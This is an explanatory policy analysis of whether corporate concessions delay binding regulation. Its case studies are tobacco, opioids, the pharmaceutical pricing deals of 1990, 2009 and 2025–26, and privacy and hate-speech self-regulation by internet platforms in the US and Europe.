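The McCain bill failed before the MSA was reached, so the MSA can't have defeated it. Senators may have known that the states could fall back on their lawsuits. After the vote, Mississippi's attorney general, Michael Moore, predicted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Defeat of Tobacco Bill* that the states would press those lawsuits. But he described going state by state as "more difficult", which hardly suggests that anyone saw it as a reason to let the bill fail.

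For the next 21 months it was unclear whether the FDA needed a new law to regulate tobacco. An appeals court had rejected the agency's 1996 rule in August 1998, but the government took the case to the Supreme Court, and many health advocates preferred the FDA's existing powers to those in the McCain bill. In March 2000 the Court ruled 5–4 against the agency. The majority reasoned that if the FDA had authority over tobacco, existing law would force it to ban cigarettes, which Congress plainly did not want. The majority also relied on Congress's repeated rejection of bills that would have granted the FDA that authority.

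The clearest period of delay is therefore the nine years after March 2000. Bills introduced in 2001 and 2002 failed to advance. Senate negotiations stalled in October 2003 because anti-smoking advocates thought the draft too weak. In July 2004 the Senate voted 78 to 15 to add a compromise version to a tax bill, but House negotiators removed it. The House passed its own version in July 2008 by 326 to 102, despite strong opposition from the George W. Bush administration. After Barack Obama became president, the bill passed the Senate by 79 to 17 and the House by 307 to 97, according to FDA Law Blog's *Congress Passes The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2009).

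The Senate majority in favor was almost as large in 2004 as in 2009. Resistance in the House and the White House therefore explains the delay from 2004 better than any loss of interest caused by the settlement.

The MSA may have mattered more before that. In 1997 the attorneys general needed Congress to complete their deal, and they were powerful allies for anyone who wanted the FDA to regulate tobacco. By the end of 1998 they had their money and no longer needed a law. This resembles the split coalition in the bargaining model. The companies also had less to gain from Congress once the largest group of lawsuits was settled.

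The settlement may also have reassured the public. *Does Mass Product Tort Litigation Facilitate or Hinder Social Legislative Reform?* (Quinn, 2012) quotes Moore calling the tobacco settlement "the most historic public health agreement in history", and anyone who believed that had little reason to press senators for legislation.

Still, the MSA left a good deal of pressure on the tobacco companies. Smokers, unions and private insurers could still sue. The federal government, which was not a party, brought its own case in 1999, and in 2006 a judge found that the companies had conspired to deceive the public about smoking. No sponsor is on record as dropping an FDA bill because of the settlement. The settlement probably deprived the campaign for FDA regulation of an important ally and perhaps set it back a few years, but most of the delay was probably due to the Supreme Court, disputes over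 the bill's strength and opposition in Washington.

### Why Philip Morris wanted the law

Philip Morris broke with much of the industry and supported FDA regulation. In 2004, the company and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the leading anti-smoking lobby, announced their "enthusiastic" support for a compromise bill.

Philip Morris had commercial reasons to support FDA regulation. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, argue that almost any regulation would tend to preserve the existing market, which Philip Morris led. They also cite a 1998 company paper that outlined an arrangement in which the government would inform smokers of the risks and adults would remain free to take them, which could shift legal responsibility away from manufacturers. UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation* (2005) reports that, in the company's own market research,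 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe. The Bush administration also cited the danger of this false belief in arguing against the bill. The final act prohibits companies from suggesting that the FDA endorses their products.

The 2009 act put the FDA's 1996 restrictions on marketing to young people into effect. The companies already observed similar restrictions under the MSA, so the act partly codified existing practice. But it went well beyond the MSA by requiring large graphic warnings and letting the FDA set standards for what cigarettes contain. It also repealed an earlier federal preemption of state rules on tobacco advertising.

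The 2009 act was also diluted. It lets the FDA require lower nicotine levels but not the complete removal of nicotine. The 1997 proposal would have let the agency propose removal after 12 years, or around the time the act ruled it out. The act also exempted menthol from its ban on flavourings and gave tobacco interests three non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee. But the companies did not get the immunity they had sought in 1997.

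Glantz and colleagues argue that the terms were weaker because advocates negotiated them when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power, then kept them after the 2008 election made a stronger law possible. The Senate vote lends this some support, since the bill had 19 more votes than it needed to end debate. But some of those votes may have depended on Philip Morris's approval, which a tougher bill would have lost.

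If Glantz and colleagues are right, the compromise over the bill did more lasting harm than the settlement. They give an example from 1970, when health advocates worked with tobacco companies to take cigarette advertisements off television and radio. Broadcasters had been required to balance those advertisements with free anti-smoking messages, which were affecting viewers more than the advertisements were. Both disappeared, and the companies moved their marketing elsewhere.

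### Opioids

Federal law already regulated prescription painkillers when the opioid lawsuits were settled, whereas tobacco had lacked a federal regulator at the time of its settlement. Congress also passed the SUPPORT Act in 2018, while the opioid lawsuits were still going on. The act dealt with treatment, health coverage and law enforcement, and required drug distributors to run systems for spotting suspicious orders.

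In July 2021 the three largest distributors, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years. Johnson & Johnson, which had made opioids, agreed to pay up to $5 billion over nine years. The distributors promised to send their shipment data to an independent clearinghouse, so that a pharmacy could no longer hide unusually large orders by spreading them across several suppliers. Johnson & Johnson promised not to sell opioids for ten years, or to lobby on them. The ban on sales had little effect on the company, as it had already left the US market in 2020.

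Governments had learned from the tobacco settlement by the time they settled with opioid companies. The Congressional Research Service suggests that many cities and counties brought their own opioid cases partly because most states had not shared their tobacco settlement money. The 2021 opioid agreements gave local governments a share and required that at least 85 percent of the money going to states and localities be spent on addressing the epidemic. The payments also don't depend on how many opioids the companies sell, which removes the most direct reason for a government to want sales to continue.

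The Sackler family, which owned OxyContin's maker, Purdue Pharma, offered billions of dollars through the company's bankruptcy in exchange for protection from lawsuits, including suits by people who had not agreed to the deal. In June 2024 the Supreme Court held that bankruptcy law did not allow the protection to cover suits by those people. The cigarette companies had faced much the same limit in 1997, when they needed Congress to bind people outside their settlement. In November 2025 a bankruptcy judge approved a new Purdue plan worth about $7.4 billion, funded mostly by the Sacklers. People who reject the new deal can still sue the family. The plan also ends the Sacklers' ownership of Purdue and bars them from selling opioids in the United States.

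The evidence that opioid regulation slowed after the settlements is mixed. In November 2020 the Drug Enforcement Administration proposed a rule on how distributors must handle suspicious orders, and it had not finished the rule when the distributors' settlement took effect in April 2022. The settlement overlapped with much of the rule and may have made it seem less urgent, but the rule was already late, and no official has given the settlement as the reason for the delay. The FDA strengthened safety warnings on opioid painkillers in 2023, after the companies had begun to pay.

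## Drug companies' price deals with the White House

The opioid settlements paid for past harm, but drug companies have also made concessions on future prices, usually when a law or rule to lower prices was close. In 1990 Merck's offer to Medicaid became the model for a law that covered the whole industry. In 2009 an $80 billion offer from the industry's trade association helped keep several price measures out of President Obama's health reform. Since September 2025, 26 companies have made separate deals with the Trump administration. The deals appear to exempt these companies from a binding rule that the administration later issued.

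### Merck's offer in 1990

In 1990 hospitals and other bulk buyers routinely got discounts from drug makers, while Medicaid generally did not. Senator David Pryor of Arkansas was preparing a bill that would make companies bid for Medicaid's business. A company that lost the bidding could lose much of its Medicaid market to a rival with a similar drug.

That April, Merck, then the world's largest drug maker, offered Medicaid discounts worth more than $20 million a year. A Merck spokesman conceded in the Los Angeles Times' *Leading Drug Firm to Cut Price on Products Sold to Medicaid* that the offer was partly a response to Pryor's bill.

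According to the Pink Sheet, a trade newsletter, Merck would give a state its "best price", the lowest it charged any buyer, only if the state paid for every Merck drug that had no competing version. Merck officials said the main aim was to keep Medicaid open to the company's future products. Merck's plan would have guaranteed that access, which Pryor's bidding would have put at risk.

By July the president of the industry association said four or five more companies would give Medicaid their best price, and he credited Pryor with the impetus, according to Medtech Insight's *Medicaid Price Discount Plans Percolating*. So far this fits the bargaining model, in which companies concede under threat. But the offers did not make Pryor give up on a law. According to the Pink Sheet, he wrote to other members of Congress on 30 August that the Merck and Pfizer plans could be workable starting points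 for federal legislation, and that Congress should seriously consider only plans that gave Medicaid the best price.

The industry association instead wanted a fixed percentage rebate, which a company pays back to the programme after a sale. By then Merck had signed contracts with more than 20 states and Glaxo with nine. The Pink Sheet noted that both companies could lose these contracts if Congress demanded larger discounts.

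Congress made rebates compulsory that autumn, copying both parts of Merck's bargain, the best price and the access. Any company that wanted Medicaid to cover its brand-name drugs had to give its best price, although the required discount could not exceed 25 percent in 1991 or 50 percent in 1992. It also owed an extra rebate if it raised prices faster than inflation. In return, states had to cover all but a limited number of drugs, according to the Pink Sheet's summary of the law.

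The law required larger rebates than Merck had offered. The company's contract with Texas originally gave rebates averaging about 10 percent, and Pink Sheet's *Merck rebates to Texas* reports that Merck raised them to 12.5 percent to comply.

Merck's offer probably helped remove the bidding provision, which the final law did not include. Pryor's letter shows that the companies' plans influenced what replaced it, though he might have had to drop bidding anyway to win votes. The offer did little to weaken the case for some kind of law, because Merck could promise only its own prices, and a state that wanted the same terms from every manufacturer would have had to negotiate with each of them.

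Merck also had reason to want its competitors bound by rules too. It later campaigned to keep the best-price rule when others proposed a flat rebate. If its best price in Texas was only about 10 percent below its usual price, the rule cost it less than it cost companies that gave hospitals large discounts. DuPont and Philip Morris likewise supported rules that would be harder on their rivals.

A law that copies a company's offer can also spread the offer's flaws. Suppose a hospital chain buys 1,000 packs of a drug and Medicaid buys 5,000. Before the law, cutting the chain's price by $10 a pack cost the manufacturer $10,000. Once Medicaid is entitled to the same price, the same cut costs $60,000, so the manufacturer may refuse it. The economist Fiona Scott Morton found evidence that the rule raised prices for some buyers outside Medicaid, although hospital prices changed little.

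### The $80 billion agreement of 2009

Medicare, the public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, began covering ordinary prescriptions in 2006 through Part D. The law that created Part D barred the government from negotiating drug prices. Obama's health reform was a chance to change that, because Democrats controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress.

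In mid-June 2009 the White House reached an agreement with the industry association, by then called PhRMA. The White House had asked for $100 billion in savings and settled for about $80 billion over ten years, according to a memo by Republican staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2012). The public knew the broad outline at the time. Emails between the two sides, released by House Republicans in 2012, showed more clearly what the industry had received in return.

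The emails show that PhRMA agreed to the $80 billion to avoid several specific measures. According to the trade magazine MM&M, these included drug imports and price controls on Part D drugs for "dual eligibles", people who have both Medicare and Medicaid. Under the 1990 law, companies had owed Medicaid rebates on these people's drugs until Part D took over the coverage. According to AJMC's *W.H. Pushed Hard for PhRMA Health Reform Deal*, which summarises a Politico report, industry executives' emails confirmed that White House officials had agreed to "kill" efforts in Congress to allow imports.

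Besides promising savings, PhRMA agreed to spend $150 million on advertising in support of the law, The Washington Times (2012) reported. The House Energy and Commerce Committee says that nearly $70 million went to two advocacy groups. It also says the emails link PhRMA's decision to fund advertisements to the policies the administration had agreed to back.

These measures had real support in Congress. The reform bill the House passed in November 2009 would have required rebates for dual eligibles and directed the government to negotiate Part D prices. The Senate version, which became the basis of the law, did neither. An amendment to allow drug imports won a Senate majority that December, 51 to 48, but needed 60 votes.

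The evidence of forestalling on imports and rebates is much better than anything in the tobacco case. The participants named the measures in writing and described an exchange, and the final law left those measures out. The evidence on negotiation is weaker, because MM&M's list does not mention it separately. The emails also came from political opponents of the law, who chose which ones to release.

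Two leading Democrats on the committee, Henry Waxman and Diana DeGette, called the Republican investigation misleading and full of errors, and they defended the deal. In The Washington Times (2012), they argued that presidents have always enlisted private industry to pass major legislation and that the drug provisions had already saved millions of older people more than $3 billion. California Healthline's *GOP Questions White House's Health Reform Deals With Rx Industry* reports that they also said the press had covered the agreement extensively in 2009 and 2010.

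They accept that the White House traded something away but argue that the trade was worth it. There is a good case for that. The bill was bogging down in the summer of 2009, and the industry's commitment gave Obama some momentum, according to the Associated Press report in Fox News' *ObamaCare and drug companies*. In December the bill got exactly the 60 votes it needed to end debate in the Senate, so losing one senator would have stopped it. The industry was willing to spend $150 million supporting the bill and could have spent as much attacking it.

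The concession also became binding. The 2010 law raised the minimum Medicaid rebate on most brand-name drugs from 15.1 to 23.1 percent, which companies could not withdraw as they could a pledge. But most of the people who gained health insurance from the reform were not the Medicare patients who would have benefited from lower prices. A deal can therefore benefit the public overall and still prevent a rule that one group needed.

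Congress did not give Medicare the power to negotiate drug prices until the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which passed without any Republican votes. The PhRMA deal cannot explain the whole twelve-year gap, because from 2011 to the start of 2021 Republicans held the presidency or at least one chamber of Congress, and most opposed negotiation. Still, the gap shows how valuable a well-timed concession can be to an industry. Activists can return later, as Lyon argued, but in this case their next good opportunity did not come for more than a decade.

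The first negotiated prices, for ten drugs, took effect in January 2026. *Trump's Big Pharma Giveaway*, by Senate Finance Committee Democrats, cites estimated savings of $6 billion for taxpayers and $1.5 billion for patients. Prices for 15 more drugs take effect in January 2027. *CMS makes it official, codifying Medicare drug price negotiations established under IRA* (Kansteiner, 2026) reports that the agency that runs Medicare wrote the programme into its regulations in November 2026, while companies were still challenging it in court.

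### Most-favoured-nation deals since 2025

President Trump instead pursued most-favoured-nation pricing, under which Americans would pay no more for a drug than people in other wealthy countries. In May 2025 he signed an order that threatened to impose such prices by regulation if voluntary measures did not make enough progress. In July he wrote to 17 companies with his demands and gave them until 29 September. Pfizer's deal came a day after the deadline, according to Manatt's *White House Announces MFN Deal With Pfizer*. The administration had 17 agreements by May 2026. Deals with nine mid-sized companies brought the total to 26 on 31 August, according to Semuels's *What Trump's Most-Favored-Nation Deal Means for Drug Prices* (2026).

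The companies agreed to offer Medicaid foreign prices on existing drugs, launch new drugs at prices comparable to those abroad, and sell some drugs directly to patients at a discount through a government website, TrumpRx. According to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Savings from Most-Favored-Nation (MFN) Drug Pricing Policy* (2026), the administration sets the foreign price by taking what manufacturers actually receive in eight countries (Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Switzerland), adjusting for differences in national income, and using the second-lowest figure.

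In return, the companies got relief from tariffs. In April 2026 Trump announced a 100 percent tariff on imported patented drugs, with lower rates for some countries. According to the Senate Democrats' report, a company that agreed to move production to the United States would pay 20 percent, and one that also signed a pricing agreement would pay nothing until 20 January 2029. For companies outside the original 17, the tariff was due to start on 29 September 2026. The nine mid-sized companies signed four weeks before that date, and Bettelheim (2026) reported in *Nine more drugmakers cut pricing deals with Trump* that they expected to avoid the tariffs. Companies may therefore have signed mainly to avoid the tariffs, and less out of concern about price regulation.

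Much about the deals is still secret. *Trump administration pressed on details of drug price deals* (Axios, 2026) reports that an administration official said the agreements contained commercially sensitive information and would not be released. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained copies of the Pfizer and Eli Lilly agreements, but the government had blacked out substantial parts. Public Citizen describes the case as ongoing.

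### How much the deals save

The White House economists expect $529 billion in savings over ten years from lower prices on new drugs, which depends on medicines that companies have yet to launch. Their Medicaid estimate is easier to check. They start with $30 billion a year that Medicaid spends on the relevant drugs after rebates, and assume that it pays 2.5 times the foreign price on average. Matching the foreign price would then save, in billions of dollars a year,

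30 × (1 − 1 / 2.5) = 18.

They expect patients to use more of the cheaper drugs, which would offset a fifth of the saving and leave $14.4 billion a year. The annual saving would fall as older drugs lose their patents, so the ten-year total is $64.3 billion.

An independent study in the medical journal JAMA estimated that foreign prices could save 47 states and the District of Columbia $8.6 billion, according to Becker's *Most-favored-nation pricing could save Medicaid $8.6B*. That is about 35 percent of net spending on the drugs studied, whereas the White House calculation assumes a 60 percent price cut. The two estimates may cover different drugs, but the gap suggests that the assumption of 2.5 is too high.

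Even the lower figure may be optimistic if companies can leave drugs out, and the Senate Democrats say several have implied they can. Public Citizen says most of the deals reportedly last three years, far short of the ten in the White House estimate. It also says companies have not told investors to expect a large financial effect.

Concessions in Medicaid also cost the companies little, because the program already got steep discounts, largely thanks to the 1990 law. The Senate Democrats cite a Congressional Budget Office analysis that put the average net price of a top-selling brand-name prescription at $118 in Medicaid, compared with $343 in Medicare Part D. The White House economists acknowledge that Medicaid sometimes already pays less than the foreign price. The binding rules concerned Medicare, where prices were much higher.

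### Exemptions from a binding rule

On 19 December 2025, the day nine companies announced deals, the administration proposed two mandatory Medicare programmes that would make drug companies pay rebates based on foreign prices. GLOBE would cover Part B drugs, mostly those that doctors give in clinics, and GUARD would cover Part D drugs. The government expected GUARD alone to save $14.1 billion over seven years, according to AMCP (2025), an association of managed care pharmacists. A later presentation by AMCP (2026) called the two programmes "the sticks", designed to make refusing a deal more expensive than accepting one.

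Eleven days after the proposal, the Medicare agency gave itself discretion to waive its other programmes for companies that joined its voluntary Medicaid programme, according to LegisLink's *Most Favored Nation (MFN) Models*. By March, companies with deals had said publicly that they were exempt from GLOBE and GUARD, according to a congressional letter described by the law firm Mintz (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins concluded in *Healthcare & Life Sciences* (2026) that the nine mid-sized companies also appeared to have waivers.

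The administration issued the final GLOBE rule on 30 September 2026. It starts in January 2027 in areas with about a quarter of traditional Medicare patients, and it is mandatory for makers of eligible drugs that are "not otherwise excluded" (Grossi, 2026, *CMS Finalizes Mandatory GLOBE Model to Test Lower Part B Drug Costs*). PhRMA sued a week later to have the whole rule struck down (Grossi, 2026, *PhRMA Sues to Block CMS Most Favored Nation Model for Part B*). GUARD was still a proposal in early September.

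*A hidden tradeoff in Trump's MFN drug deals* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites an estimate that the deals, through these exemptions, could reduce projected Medicare savings by nearly 80 percent. The estimate comes from the lead author of a study at the hospital group Mass General Brigham. The binding rule would then exist, but the companies would keep most of the money it was supposed to save.

Exempting a company from a rule has much the same effect as weakening the rule, even though no bill lost a provision here. When the voluntary Medicaid programme first appeared, FDA Law Blog's *CMS Announces GENEROUS Model for Most Favored Nation Pricing in Medicaid* raised the question of whether it was a mild substitute for the regulation that Trump had threatened. The administration later did regulate, but apparently not the companies that had signed. Officials may never have wanted a rule for the whole industry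 and may have proposed one only to get deals. In that case, the companies escaped a rule that might never have applied to them. But the administration finished GLOBE after the largest companies had signed, which suggests that at least part of the threat was real.

### Why Congress has not codified the deals

The administration has asked Congress to write the deals into law, but Congress has not yet done so. In November, LaPointe reported in *Republicans contend with lack of drug policy action, despite controlling Congress* (2026) that industry opposition and delays had stalled drug price reform, even though lawmakers at a Senate hearing agreed that costs were too high.

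Republican opposition to a law came before the deals, though the deals may have made one seem less urgent. In July 2025 every Republican senator voted against an amendment that would have kept Medicare's negotiated prices no higher than those in other major countries, according to the Senate HELP Committee minority (2025). Pfizer signed the first deal more than two months later. That July, Congress also exempted some expensive drugs from Medicare negotiation or delayed when they could be negotiated. The Senate HELP Committee minority gives the example of Merck's cancer drug Keytruda, which costs $210,000 in the United States and $88,100 in France. The delay was already law when Merck signed its deal.

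Secrecy is a more direct obstacle. The Senate Democrats argue that Congress cannot codify agreements it has not seen, and have introduced a bill that would force the administration to publish them. By contrast, Merck announced its terms to the states in 1990, so Pryor could compare them with other companies' offers and use them as the starting point for a law.

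## Platform self-regulation in the United States and Europe

Largely the same American internet companies have made promises to governments in the United States and Europe. In the United States, they promised to respect people's privacy, and Congress has still not passed a general privacy law, more than 26 years after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer protection agency, asked for one. In Europe, they promised to remove hate speech and limit disinformation. Germany passed a binding law within 19 months of the first promise, and the European Union (EU) followed in 2022.

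The promises covered different subjects, which explains some of the contrast. The American constitution would rule out most laws against hate speech. But Europe has also regulated privacy, with a directive in 1995 and a stricter regulation in 2016, so the difference in subjects can't be the whole explanation.

### Giving self-regulation more time

In June 1998 the FTC published its first survey of commercial websites. In a broad sample, 92 percent collected personal information and only 14 percent disclosed anything about what they did with it. The FTC asked Congress at once for a law covering websites aimed at children, and Congress passed one that October. The FTC held off on requesting a law for all other websites, and later told Congress that promising industry efforts deserved more time.

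A majority of the commissioners gave the same advice in July 1999, according to the FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000). A Georgetown University survey had just found that only 10 percent of busy websites even touched on all four of the agency's privacy principles: notice of what a site collects, choice over its use, access to one's own data, and security.

This is good evidence of forestalling, because officials gave voluntary action as their reason for waiting. Congress might well have rejected a general privacy law in 1998 anyway, since children's privacy was an easier cause. But the FTC lost almost two years, and by the time it asked for a law, a presidential election was less than six months away.

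The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) recommended privacy legislation in May 2000, by three votes to two, after a new survey. All of the busiest sites now posted some kind of privacy disclosure, but only 42 percent of those collecting personal information even partly followed all four privacy principles. In a random sample, the figure was 20 percent. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the recommendation an "unwarranted reversal." At a hearing three days after the FTC's report came out, most members of the Senate Commerce Committee seemed interested in at least requiring adequate notice, according to FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation; Senate Committee Expresses Interest*.

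### The advertisers' code

Companies that placed advertisements across many websites posed a separate problem because they built profiles of people who had never heard of them. Eight of the largest formed the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) in November 1999 and negotiated a code of conduct with the FTC and the Commerce Department. The law firm WilmerHale's *Privacy Standards Emerge for Online Profiling* describes the companies as seeking to avoid new federal privacy regulations. According to a note in the World Privacy Forum's *The National Advertising Initiative*, privacy groups complained that officials had not let them keep or distribute the documents under discussion.

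The code was fairly substantive. Members would require the websites they worked with to tell visitors about the profiling, and visitors could opt out. Members would not build profiles from identifiable information about people's sexual behaviour or sensitive medical and financial details. They also agreed to outside enforcement or, failing that, independent audits with published results.

In July 2000, the FTC announced that all five commissioners applauded the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) code, but the agency still asked for a law. The FTC's *Online Profiling* (2000) explains that NAI members accounted for over 90 percent of the industry, but only a law could bind the rest. A code could not stop a member from leaving, make a new company join, or reach websites that had no direct contract with a member.

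The proposed law would have included a safe harbour, under which companies that followed an approved code would count as complying. The FTC thought the NAI's code had a good case for approval. It was treating the code as a basis for legislation, much as Senator Pryor had treated Merck's offer to Medicaid. But trade press readers could easily have missed this. The title of E-Commerce Times' *FTC Backs Away from Net Privacy Regulation* suggests that the agency had given up on a law, although the article quotes an FTC official saying that legislation was still necessary.

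Swindle dissented again. He argued that his colleagues could not identify the other 10 percent or show that they were doing harm, and that calling for a law would discourage industries from regulating themselves. Later events suggest that the threat of a law encouraged self-regulation. After that threat receded, the NAI dwindled to a handful of members, partly because several of its founders closed or were acquired in the dot-com crash. It rewrote its code in 2008, after the FTC had begun to examine online tracking again.

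### The FTC changes its mind

In October 2001, President George W. Bush's new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, said the agency needed "more law enforcement, not more laws". In *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, Muris (2001) promised 50 percent more resources for privacy but argued against seeking new legislation. He said that customers could barely understand the privacy notices a 1999 law had recently made banks send out, and that rules for websites alone made little sense when companies collected even more data offline. With the internet growing more slowly, he also wanted better evidence on the costs of legislation.

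The NAI's code is not among these reasons. Muris did praise the industry's "impressive" response on privacy notices, saying that 2 percent of all sites had posted one in 1998 and virtually all of the most popular sites had by 2000. Those figures cover two different groups of sites, and his own endnote gives a rise from 2 to 62 percent. The larger problem is that his count ignored what the notices promised, which had led his predecessors to use the same 2000 survey to argue for a law.

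The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 probably didn't change the FTC's position, although they clearly changed Washington's priorities. Muris gave the speech three weeks after the attacks, but he said he had spent four months preparing his plan, and he described national security as outside the FTC's remit. The attacks may have made an online privacy bill harder to pass. The Senate Commerce Committee still approved one in May 2002, but it never reached the full Senate.

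The change of administration is a better explanation for why the FTC, under its new chairman, dropped its request for privacy legislation. CBS News' *A New Approach To Privacy* (2001) called Muris's speech a reversal of Clinton-era policy, and eWeek's *FTCs Muris Says No to Privacy Legislation* notes that Robert Pitofsky, chairman until earlier that year, urged Congress to legislate. The FTC majority under Pitofsky had seen the NAI's code and still wanted a law.

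Muris did support some binding rules. In the same speech, he proposed a national do-not-call list, although the marketing industry already ran a voluntary one. He could create it by amending an existing FTC rule, without a new law. The list opened in 2003. When a court ruled that September that the FTC had lacked the authority to create it, within two days both houses of Congress voted to grant that authority. The industry's voluntary list did not stop the FTC, which was willing to act and had a rule it could amend.

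### Do Not Track

The advertisers made their next large promise at a White House event in February 2012, where a coalition of their trade groups said that within months it would honour a browser setting telling websites not to track the user. The FTC's staff had proposed such a setting, and Senator Jay Rockefeller had a bill to make companies obey it. The companies behind the promise delivered almost 90 percent of the advertising based on people's browsing.

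The advertising coalition's pledge to honour Do Not Track was broad, but it still let companies collect data for purposes such as market research. It also depended on agreement about what the setting meant. In May 2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser would switch Do Not Track on by default. The coalition objected that a default was not a user's choice, and in October it said its members need not honour the default setting. The advertisers had some grounds for this objection, but they also had a lot to lose if most people sent the signal. In September 2013 the coalition left the group writing a technical standard, and the group closed in 2019 with no standard in general use.

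Rockefeller reintroduced the bill in February 2013 and said that the industry had failed to keep its promise. The bill still did not pass. Republicans controlled the House and had little interest in it, so it might have failed even if the industry had promised nothing.

California eventually turned the idea into law. Its regulators require businesses to obey a similar browser signal, and browsers must offer one from January 2027, some 15 years after the 2012 promise that was supposed to make such a law unnecessary. The law protects only California residents.

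### Facebook's $5 billion settlement

In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Congress summoned Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and members of both parties talked about a general privacy law. Facebook was already under a 2012 Federal Trade Commission order settling charges that it had deceived users. In July 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order, by far the largest privacy penalty the agency had imposed.

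The settlement also restricted Facebook's conduct for 20 years. The company had to set up an independent privacy committee on its board, review new products for privacy risks and submit to an outside assessor. Zuckerberg had to certify compliance personally, and false certification could bring penalties. Facebook could no longer target advertisements using phone numbers that people had given for security, and it needed consent for new uses of facial recognition.

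Two of the five commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, voted against the settlement with Facebook. Chopra objected that Facebook could still collect as much data as before and that the terms did not change the financial incentives behind the violations. The settlement also released the company and its executives from claims that they had broken the 2012 order before 12 June 2019. Slaughter would have taken Facebook and Zuckerberg to court, and a trial would have exposed more of what executives knew.

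The FTC majority replied that the agency was unlikely to win more in court and that limits on data collection were a matter for Congress. That fairly describes the agency's powers, and it makes the settlement poor evidence that concessions forestall legislation, since the officials who signed it were also asking for a law. New bills appeared within months, and in July 2022 a House committee approved a general privacy bill by 53 votes to 2.

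### Still no federal privacy law

As of December 2026, the United States has no general federal privacy law. Neither the 2022 bill nor its 2024 successor got a vote on the House floor, according to the law firm Wiley's *SECURE Act US House Introduces New National Privacy Framework*. The latest bill, the SECURE Data Act, was introduced in April 2026. LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026) lists 11 sponsors, all Republicans.

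The main dispute is over federal preemption. In Quinlan (2026), *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, a privacy lawyer says some earlier bills failed because lawmakers from California and other states did not want to lose their states' laws. The SECURE Data Act revived the argument. Republicans want one national standard, while Democrats want to keep stronger state protections. The privacy group EPIC opposes the bill, arguing in its *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act* that weak rules combined with broad preemption are worse than no federal law.

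The longer Congress takes to pass a privacy law, the more state laws there are to fight over. Twenty-one states had comprehensive privacy laws by April 2026, and Quinlan reports recent additions in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama. Delay can therefore make a federal law less likely to pass, while state laws give many Americans binding protection.

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The result upends Republican plans to override state privacy laws, according to *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026). It doesn't settle what a Democratic bill would contain or whether President Trump would sign it.

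### Germany measures a promise

In 2015 Germany took in hundreds of thousands of refugees, and racist posts multiplied on social media. Many of the posts were illegal because incitement to hatred is a crime in Germany. That September the justice minister, Heiko Maas, set up a task force with Facebook, Google, Twitter and civil society groups. In December the companies promised to judge reported posts by German law as well as their own rules, and to review most reports within 24 hours.

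The government then had an outside youth protection organisation, jugendschutz.net, test whether the platforms were removing illegal posts. Its staff used ordinary accounts to report posts they considered illegal and counted how many were taken down.

| Platform | Removed, 2016 test | Removed, early 2017 test |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 46% | 39% |
| YouTube | 10% | 90% |
| Twitter | 1% | 1% |

After the first test, Maas warned that he would consider legislation if the companies didn't improve. On 14 March 2017 he presented the second set of results and a draft law. The draft's official explanation cited the figures and concluded that the voluntary commitments had brought some improvement but not enough, which is unusually direct evidence that a broken promise led to a law.

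Germany's parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act on 30 June 2017. Platforms with more than two million registered users in Germany had to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal posts within seven days. They also had to publish regular reports on how they handled complaints. Violations could bring fines of up to €50 million. Legislators had softened the draft by loosening the seven-day deadline and letting platforms refer difficult cases to an approved self-regulatory body.

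The law applied to YouTube, although YouTube had done most of what Maas asked. A company that keeps its commitments is still bound by a general law if its competitors break theirs, which weakens its incentive to keep them. The tests covered only a few hundred posts, and jugendschutz.net's staff, rather than judges, decided what was illegal. Critics feared that platforms facing large fines would delete lawful posts to be safe.

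Maas had other reasons to act. The 2016 American election had made politicians nervous about false stories online, and Germany had an election coming in September 2017. But those worries don't explain why the law focused on complaints and deadlines, which were the subject of the promise.

Facebook then made itself look better under the new law by hiding the official complaint form behind several clicks and steering users towards its ordinary reporting tool. In the first half of 2018 it counted 1,704 complaints under the law, while YouTube and Twitter each counted more than 200,000. In 2019 the authorities fined Facebook €2 million for an incomplete report. A binding rule also depends on someone checking the numbers, but in this case the authorities could impose a fine.

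### The EU's two codes

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, agreed a similar code on hate speech with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube in May 2016. Organisations across the EU reported posts during test periods of several weeks, and the Commission published the results.

| Results published | Reports reviewed within 24 hours | Reported posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
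| June 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 82% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |

When the first results came out, the justice commissioner, Věra Jourová, warned the companies to improve quickly if they wanted to avoid legislation. They improved, and in January 2018 Jourová said she did not favour hard regulation, because of the risk to free speech. For terrorist content, by contrast, the Commission proposed a binding one-hour deadline that September. The hate speech code probably delayed an EU law by delivering much of what the Commission had asked for, which is close to the fair bargain in Lyon's account. Germany's new law may account for part of the improvement, since it came into force while removals were rising.

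The later decline fits Glachant's model, in which companies keep their promises only under threat. By 2021 the Commission had already proposed a law, so the companies had less to gain from good results. A different mix of platforms and reports could also have produced the decline.

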